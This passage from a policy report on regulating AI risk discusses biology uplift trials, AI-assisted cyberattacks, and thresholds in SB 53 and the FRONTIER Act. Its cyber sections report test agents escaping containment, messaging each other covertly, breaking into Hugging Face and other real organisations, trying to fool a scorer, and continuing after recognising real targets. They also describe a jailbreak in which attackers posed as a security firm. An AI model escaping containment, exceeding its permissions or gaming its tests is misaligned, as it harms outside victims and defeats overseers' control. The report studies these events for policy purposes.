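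"No statistically significant help" means that chance could explain the difference between the groups, not that there was no difference. In OpenAI's study, experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts with only the internet. The equivalent gain for students was 0.25 points. A larger study might have shown whether these gains were real or due to chance. The models are long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

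Peppin and colleagues concluded that biological harm from AI was a future risk rather than an immediate threat. They wrote that dismissing the possibility would be "irresponsible", and called for studies with proper control groups and realistic conditions that covered more of the risk chain.

### A trial with 153 novices

A research organisation called Active Site ran an experiment close to what they had asked for. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a working biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet.

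Earlier laboratory studies enrolled ten people or fewer. One, a 2025 pilot among staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, found signs that a model helped, but the difference was not statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the new trial the largest and longest of its kind.

The participants worked on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core series: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The staff set the goals but gave no instructions on how to reach them. Each person had up to 39 four-hour sessions and could try a task as often as they liked. The models ran without the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests.

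To prevent bias, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the participants began work, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' own safety body, helped fund the trial. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

To keep AI out of the internet-only condition, the researchers had to block chatbots and the AI-written summaries that search engines now place above their results. Four people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. A baseline of "the internet without AI" is still useful because it stays fixed, but it no longer describes what most people find when they search.

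| Measure | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people with high attendance | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

On the main measure, the group with models did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They did better at growing cells, though the difference was statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions. People with models also got further through the steps of the tasks, leading the internet group at 21 of the 22 points that the researchers tracked, but they seldom finished the whole sequence.

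Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. They put the probability that the effect is positive at 86%. This combined estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers turned to it after the planned analysis proved uninformative.

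Errors found in the participants' chat logs may explain why the models did not help more. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, mistakes a beginner may not notice. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from a written description. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to the models became less confident in them, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped them.

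### How much the null result rules out

Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a large effect, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

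Still, the result is evidence against the more alarming predictions. If mid-2025 models had made laboratory work easy for beginners, far more than four people out of 77 would have finished. One of the people who ran the trial reported in a post published by METR (2026) that the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of current risk. The experts' predictions had probably relied too much on written tests, where models were already beating specialists.

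The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and paid the participants. Participants did not have to hide what they were doing or combine the separate steps into a complete project. A person who succeeded would therefore still have been far from able to make a weapon.

In other ways the trial was harder. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, could not study outside the sessions and could not ask another person for help. Forty per cent of those with models never uploaded an image, so they missed the chance to ask what was wrong with the cells they were looking at. A determined attacker might spend a year learning what a model can do, but practice may matter less than one would expect, since participants who used the models more or uploaded more images did no better at growing cells.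 METR's post leaves open whether trials of this kind overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

The trial also provides little evidence about how many people would attempt an attack, because the organisers assigned everyone the same goal. If models lead more people to believe they can do such work, attempts could increase even if each is no more likely to succeed, which would raise the probability in the marginal-risk formula.

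The age of the models also limits the trial's findings. Most participants' sessions took place before OpenAI released GPT-5 on day 28 of the trial, and no one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the think tank GovAI, describes newer systems called agents, which carry out a series of actions with software tools and can run some biological design work by themselves. It adds that experts can use agents to test many more designs than before. A trial of beginners following established procedures cannot detect this kind of help, which might make an attack more severe as well as more likely.

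Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result is still useful for judging later models, because it gives researchers a success rate for beginners without AI, a figure people had previously disagreed about. If a similar trial in 2027 finds that 25% of the group using a model finish, that finding will be hard to dismiss as speculation.

The trial supports Cohere's suspicion that studies of information alone exaggerate the danger. But it also compared models with the internet and included laboratory work, so Cohere's criticisms of the early studies no longer apply to the whole field. The trial also shows that independent researchers can measure part of the biological risk, namely how much models help novices.

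### The same generation of models on written tasks

A second study found a far larger effect with similar models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English or philosophy, and 47 had studied science or engineering. Participants who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

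Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The comparison may overstate the novices' relative performance, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time. The experts also could not use models, so the result shows what a model can add to a beginner's knowledge, but not that the beginner has become an expert.

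The two studies are compatible. Much of the work in Zhang and colleagues' study was finding and applying knowledge, which is what language models do best. In the laboratory, participants also had to keep cells alive and notice when something had gone wrong. A regulator who saw only the written results would overestimate how much the models helped beginners in practice, but might underestimate how much knowledge the models contained if given only the laboratory results.

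Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. The novices were apparently not getting all the help the models could give, which is a reason to expect bigger gains from trained users, at least on written work. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

### The developers' own ratings

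Frontier developers were more cautious than the laboratory result alone would suggest. In July 2025, while the trial was under way, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" for biological and chemical risk. On OpenAI's scale, a "High" model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this and had applied the rating as a precaution.

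Anthropic had taken a similar step in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that it did so partly because its own trials had found notable help with acquiring biological weapons. The company's current policy has two thresholds. CB-1 concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic treats its leading models as if they had reached it. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more damage. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although it said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

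These ratings are compatible with the trial. Hong and colleagues could not show that models helped novices complete the core sequence, and OpenAI could not rule out that its models would give meaningful help. An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with both conclusions. A company that wants proof of danger before it acts will read the figures as Cohere might, while one that wants proof of safety will add safeguards.

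Anthropic has also tested people with much more training. In a 2026 trial with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs drew up plans for a catastrophic scenario. Those with the model earned an average of 64% of the available marks, against 37% for those with only the internet. The difference is substantial, but the graders considered none of the plans fully viable. The trial also assessed only written plans, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial that measures how much models help experts.

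Outsiders can run public biology tests on a model once it is available, but they usually cannot repeat a developer's private trial because they don't have the same tasks or scoring guides, and the public version of the model may refuse the questions. Reports can also leave out basic facts. Peppin and colleagues could not find the number or expertise of the participants in Anthropic's 2024 study. They also noted that the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on all three early studies that used the internet as a baseline, so the results were less independent than they looked.

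Trials like Active Site's are easier to trust because the researchers registered the main measure in advance and published the methods and results in detail. According to METR's post, the trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading set of biology test questions. Time is a greater difficulty than money, because four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and a company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

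The post therefore proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. If a trial found a serious risk, the developer of a closed model could tighten its safeguards, but the developer of an open model could not, because people would already have copies. The proposal therefore works least well for open models, whose supporters have argued most strongly for judging a release by its marginal risk.

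## Cyberattacks and loss of control as tests of the observed-risk rule

Nobody has publicly reported a biological attack aided by a language model, but AI systems have broken into real computer networks. These intrusions can be used to check what a rule limited to observed risks would have covered, and when. In February 2025 Cohere listed autonomy and self-replication among the abilities whose catastrophic risks it considered speculative. Seventeen months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company without any person telling them to.

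### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

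People chose the targets and made the main decisions, such as when to move from scouting a network to attacking it and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The group persuaded Claude to help by pretending to work for legitimate security firms. In intrusions Anthropic identified in June 2025, people had directed the work much more closely.

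The harm was the theft of information, and Anthropic reports no destroyed equipment or injuries. The model's errors made the spies' work harder, because its output included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work and public information presented as secret discoveries. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic names no victims, so outsiders cannot easily check its account or the 80–90% estimate.

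This case fits the observed-risk rule fairly well because it involved malicious users and real victims. From November 2025, even a standard limited to harms that had already happened could have covered AI-run espionage. It would probably have called for developers to watch for suspicious use and ban the accounts responsible.

### AISI's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. In its simpler tests, a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

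A real attack requires many such steps in a row, so AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking full control of it requires 32 steps, starting with scouting the network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours in total. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

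The simulation harmed no one, and it was easier than a real attack. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, which nobody was defending, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also tracks how long an expert would need to do the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulated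 network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

These estimates are rough. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer show where those models would start to fail.

The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' safety body, sees long-term trends rather than a sudden jump. It cites a largely correct forecast from early 2025 that scores on a software engineering test would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The Forum and AISI used different measures, and a percentage score has little room to show acceleration as it nears 100. But on either account, people who followed the measurements had reason to expect models to be much better at hacking by the summer of 2026.

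### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models got out and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

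OpenAI's technical report, published in August, found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets, which limited the danger to users. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials. It wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting".

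OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway.

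The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Many had received problems that were impossible to solve as set, and they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR's investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the explanation that they were looking for solutions. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and that these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed. The attack did not raise their scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

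METR's investigation was independent but limited. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of the attack. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools to read them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

### Break-ins during other tests

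After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations in six runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

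In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the host removed it about an hour later. One of the systems belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used. A third model, which Anthropic was using for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

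The UK institute, AISI, also had an incident when it ran a hacking evaluation 122 times from 25 to 28 July. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm from them, according to its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. The evaluation began four days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, so even a widely reported incident had not led a specialist government body to prevent a similar one.

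### Warning times

| Case | Earliest warning | Break-ins | Discovery | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | June 2025: Anthropic identifies intrusions in which people direct Claude closely | By September 2025 | Anthropic, mid-September 2025 | November 2025 |
| Anthropic's tests | None that Anthropic noticed | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 23–24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
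| OpenAI's tests | May 2026: agents in training reach the internet without permission | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face) and 21 July (OpenAI) |

OpenAI had more than six weeks' warning before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later. The response leaders did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of the signs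 could have triggered an earlier response.

There was also a public warning about a different model, Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic's own documentation described earlier versions taking reckless and unauthorised actions to complete users' tasks. One got out of a restricted environment and then posted about its success on public websites.

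Critics of the observed-risk rule therefore have good evidence that the precursors were measurable before July. OpenAI later measured some of them and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring tool using what it learned from the incident, so the same search in June might have missed the trend.

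When an observed-risk rule could have applied depends on what counts as an observation. If test results count, the rule could have covered AI hacking by 2025. If it requires actual harm, it could have covered espionage from November 2025, eight months before the Hugging Face attack. But the safeguards suggested by the espionage case, such as monitoring customers and banning accounts, would have done little in July 2026, because no malicious user was directing the agents and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. A rule that required harm would therefore have come too late for agents that attack outsiders on their own initiative.

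Anthropic's break-ins show another problem with waiting for observed harm. The earliest took place in April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July, and the two victims it had reached by then had noticed nothing. The harm was real and detectable during those months, but it could not have prompted a standard because nobody had looked for it.

Writing the standard would have added another delay. NIST took about 15 months after the October 2023 executive order to publish the second draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on misuse. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about ninefold in that time. With AISI's earlier estimate of eight months, it nearly quadruples. AISI cautions that its trend is not a prediction, but even at the slower rate, the standard would describe much weaker models than those in use when it was published. Starting the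 process from test results instead of harm would make it begin sooner but would not shorten it.

However, an earlier standard on catastrophic risk might also have missed the July incidents. AI 800-1 covers deliberate misuse and excludes accidents, and nobody was misusing OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had policies on catastrophic risk, and they run hacking tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. The break-ins happened during such tests. An earlier standard would have helped only if it had required developers to secure these tests.

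### Configuration errors and model behaviour

The reading most favourable to the observed-risk rule is that these were ordinary security failures. Anthropic describes the break-ins by its own models as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. The models went through a connection that should have been closed and used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Better checks of the connection and live monitoring could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. The company also supports laws on catastrophic risk, so a developer can favour such laws without accepting the more alarming reading.

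Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical review of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, focuses on gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and management. Neither was defending Cohere's rule, but both accounts fit the view that better security practice would address much of the problem.

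Many of the remedies OpenAI recommends are familiar, such as giving each account as few permissions as possible, separating systems from one another and requiring strong proof of identity. But OpenAI also warns organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. An existing security standard could keep most of its controls and still need to change its assumptions about how fast attackers work and how many targets they can pursue at once. IANS's advisers say that OpenAI's report leaves open which standards and controls the industry should adopt, so existing standards may not be sufficient.

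Other observers emphasise the models' behaviour. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and identifies several patterns behind it, including cheating on tests, refusing to give up on impossible tasks and adopting goals from other agents. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the conduct in AISI's tests "genie behavior", presumably after the genie that grants wishes in ways their owner never wanted. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases.

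The two readings imply different behavior from a model that learns its target is real. If false information about the test was the only problem, the model should then stop. Anthropic's research model stopped, but Opus 4.7 did not, even though its written reasoning eventually identified the company as real in all four of its runs. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

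The model that stopped was the newest of the three, which might mean that training is solving the problem. Anthropic hopes so but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The configuration error explains how Anthropic's models got online, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company, or why some of OpenAI's agents joined an attack they had identified as outside their task. Better security would have reduced the harm in each case, but the developers also have to change how their models behave when security fails.

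### Capability, containment and catastrophe

People conclude from these incidents that AI systems can carry out such attacks, that containment can fail, and that a catastrophe is likely. The evidence for the first conclusion is strong. Current models can find and exploit weaknesses in real networks without step-by-step human direction. AISI measured this ability in tests, Hugging Face suffered its effects, and OpenAI and Anthropic found the attacks in their own records.

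The evidence is much thinner for well-defended systems. OpenAI describes the systems its agents attacked as hardened, but most of the systems Anthropic's models broke into were easy to enter. Cooling Tower tests attacks on industrial control systems, such as those that run factories, but AISI's version has no active defenders. These cases also don't show that models can self-replicate, the other ability on Cohere's list. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out of the test environment.

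The best-supported conclusion is that containment can fail, because it failed at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI between April and July 2026. How often it fails is much less clear. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122, or about 8%. These rates are not comparable, because Anthropic counted successful break-ins across many tests, while AISI counted attempts in a single evaluation. Both are high enough to justify a standard for how developers isolate and monitor their tests. It would meet even a strict version of Cohere's criterion, because investigators have documented the failures and victims have suffered losses.

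These containment failures also fell short of a full loss of control, because the developers could still shut the agents down. OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after the alert of 19 July and reported that it had shut down the research model's family by 23 July, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. Discovering the incidents took longer than stopping them, and OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days when the alert came.

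The incidents provide little support for the third conclusion. A catastrophic cyberattack would have to reach systems whose failure could kill many people or cause enormous losses, and do lasting damage before anyone could stop it. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and the group using Claude Code was seeking information. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that sceptics also point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests but did not lead to a catastrophe when it launched. This is evidence that releasing such a model does not bring immediate disaster, though attackers may need more than a few months to learn to use one.

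The absence of mass harm is only modestly reassuring because there have been few incidents. Suppose each of METR's 44 incidents had the same independent chance, p, of becoming a catastrophe. The probability that none did would be (1 − p)^44, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 6.6%. This record is therefore compatible with a chance of one in 20 per incident or one in a million. The calculation is only an illustration, because the real incidents differed in severity and some were related. To narrow that range, a regulator needs evidence about which targets an agent could reach and how well their owners could stop it.

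## Whether a standard should attach to the use, the model or the size of the harm

An AI agent with access to a power station's controls can do far more damage than the same agent sorting a shop's invoices. Trade groups conclude from this that danger arises when somebody puts a model to work, and that standards should therefore cover the application and bind its deployer, the company that uses the model in its own business or product.

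### The argument that risk arises in use

In February 2024 NIST was collecting advice on the guidance that President Biden's executive order had called for. The Consumer Technology Association's *Comments on National Institute of Standards and Technology’s Request for Information* (2024) urged the agency to organise that guidance around applications and to avoid guidelines for models "without use context". The association contrasted self-driving cars with AI systems that write shopping lists, suggest music or control the lights at home, for which a rule strict enough for cars would be far too strict.

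The association also said that regulators already oversee many uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software that works as a medical device, and the Federal Trade Commission has said that existing credit laws apply when lenders use AI. If NIST wrote one guideline for all models, each regulator might apply it differently, and a company that sold to both hospitals and banks would have to satisfy both interpretations.

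The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) made the same case more briefly. It asked for guidance on specific sectors because AI tools "have different risks based on their utilization", and warned that small firms lack the staff and money that a uniform framework might require. It also complained that NIST's refusal of a 60-day extension left businesses time for only limited comments.

That September, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, took a position between the two sides in its comments on the first draft of AI 800-1, NIST's guidance on misuse. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Omaar praised the draft but asked NIST to separate predictable risks, such as those of drug development, from context-dependent risks, such as those of chatbots. Presumably, a model built to design medicines could also design poisons no matter who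 runs it, while the harm from a chatbot depends on who is asking and why.

That distinction would help with specialised models, but a frontier model can fall into both categories. A chatbot that drafts a landlord's letters can also help a novice with difficult biology, as Zhang and colleagues found.

The trade groups' comments are also compatible with rules on models. The Consumer Technology Association wrote that NIST guidance on evaluating specific models for knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons "would be useful". It also saw a consensus that experts should try to break high-risk systems before deployment. The association and the Chamber both asked NIST, in almost identical words, how far deployers can rely on their vendors' red-teaming. That question matters only if vendors can run tests that deployers can't easily repeat.

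The Consumer Technology Association's lobbying against SB 53 in 2025 fits its argument about use, since the California law places duties on frontier developers regardless of what their customers do with the models. The Chamber's and the Center's comments concern NIST's work in 2024, before AI agents had broken into other companies' networks. The comments illustrate the argument well but are weak evidence of what either group would accept now.

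### The same model at a bank and on the open internet

Suppose a developer sells a model to a bank, whose staff use it to summarise loan applications, and offers the same model to the public as a chatbot. The table lists who can apply each safeguard.

| Safeguard | At the bank | In the public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether loan summaries put some applicants at a disadvantage | Bank | Does not arise |
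| Control who can use the model | Bank | Developer |
| Watch for misuse | Bank, and the developer if it can see the requests | Developer |
| Test whether the model can help someone make a weapon | Developer | Developer |
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Developer | Developer |
| Prevent theft of the weights | Developer, and the bank if it runs its own copy | Developer |
| Contain the model during training and testing | Developer | Developer |

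The trade groups are right about the loan summaries. The bank has the applications, and credit law already holds it responsible for the decisions it makes.

A developer that offers a chatbot to the public is also its deployer, so a rule for deployers would apply to it anyway. It would also be hard to specify the use in such a rule, because people ask a chatbot for recipes, tax advice and help with homework, and a few may ask for help with a poison. The agencies on the Consumer Technology Association's list oversee areas such as medical devices, hiring, credit and vehicles, and none is an obvious choice to deal with a user's questions about pathogens.

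A standard for uses would also apply too late for the last two safeguards. Someone can steal a model's weights before the developer has any customers, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that involved no customers.

Placing some duties on the developer can reduce the burden on the small firms the Chamber worries about. If a standard required a weapons test for every application, thousands of deployers would have to repeat or buy a test that the developer could run once. But the developer cannot foresee everything its customers will do. If the bank connects the model to its payment system, the connection creates a danger that no test of the model alone would reveal, so the bank needs its own checks too.

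The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill now before Congress by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would put duties on the developers of frontier models. It would override state laws that impose new duties on developers over catastrophic risk, but would let states continue to regulate deployers and users through consumer protection, civil rights and privacy law.

### Five triggers and their gaps

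Every standard needs a trigger, some fact that decides when it applies.

| Trigger | What it catches well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Biased lending, faulty medical advice | Open-ended chatbots, theft of weights, accidents during testing |
| Capability | Any model with a dangerous ability, whatever its size | Abilities that nobody tested for or that the model concealed |
| Training compute | Very large models, before anyone has tested them | Smaller models that reach the same ability more efficiently |
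| Developer's revenue or spending | Companies that can afford the safeguards | Small teams, and rich laboratories with nothing to sell |
| Size of harm | Disasters | Lesser harms, and many small harms that add up |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, according to the think tank Third Way, and the FRONTIER Act, an American bill, uses 10^26. The bill counts both the original training and later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A developer knows how much compute it used without running any safety tests, which makes compute a simple way to decide which developers must investigate further.

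A fixed compute threshold can go out of date, however. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reports the criticism that such a threshold may capture routine development while missing smaller models with worrying abilities. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after four years a developer could match a model that originally took 10^26 operations with about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

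The EU addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold on the basis of the model's capabilities. The FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but not lower it. The official must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, yet those advances make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A defender of the bill could reply that computing also gets cheaper, so more ordinary companies will pass 10^26 operations, and that Congress, not the official, should decide whether to cover additional firms.

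Under the FRONTIER Act, developers with more revenue and AI spending have more duties. Everyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. If its revenue is above $5 billion and its spending is above $10 billion, it must hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

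The tiers apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and the spending figure, so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion but sold nothing would not need a published framework or an audit, even if it had the most capable model in the world. Dropping the revenue condition would close this gap.

In another paper, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, rather than particular models or uses. It points to finance and insurance, where American regulators often supervise the whole company because its products change quickly. Such supervision could cover how a developer tests its models and protects their weights. But it would miss a small group that retrains an open model to remove the model's safeguards.

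Capability is the trigger most closely tied to the danger, but it is awkward to use alone. Nobody knows whether a model is capable enough for the rule to apply until somebody tests it, and a developer the rule doesn't cover has no duty to test. This is presumably why legislators start with compute or money. The FRONTIER Act then requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds, and defines the dangers those thresholds must address by the size of the harm.

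### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* adds that the law covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

In SB 53 these figures mainly determine what a developer has to prepare for. Brookings, a research institution, says the law requires safety frameworks, incident reporting, internal governance and whistleblower protection. The law's definition of catastrophic risk clearly extends regulation here, because a developer has to plan for a disaster that has never happened. A rule limited to observed harm would not require that. Anthropic supported the bill but said it would prefer a federal law, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports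 California's AI law*.

New York and Illinois have followed California. The New Republic describes New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as a replica of California's law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a state statute on frontier safety, and says the FRONTIER Act's override is aimed at all three.

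The FRONTIER Act adopts the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but the risk must be "foreseeable and material", the model must contribute materially to the harm, and all of the harm must come from a single incident. If a model contributed to one death in each of 200 separate incidents, none of them would count, even though the total would be four times the threshold. The $1 billion must be damage to or loss of property, so a fall in a company's share price does not qualify.

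Under the bill, the incident must also result from the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. Theft includes theft by false pretences, so the bill covers a fraud that a model runs by itself. It would not normally cover a fraud by a person who used a model to write convincing emails, however much money the victims lost.

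The definition also contains a marginal-risk test, which excludes information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. This avoids the moving baseline that weakens other marginal-risk tests.

### The threshold as a condition for stopping a model

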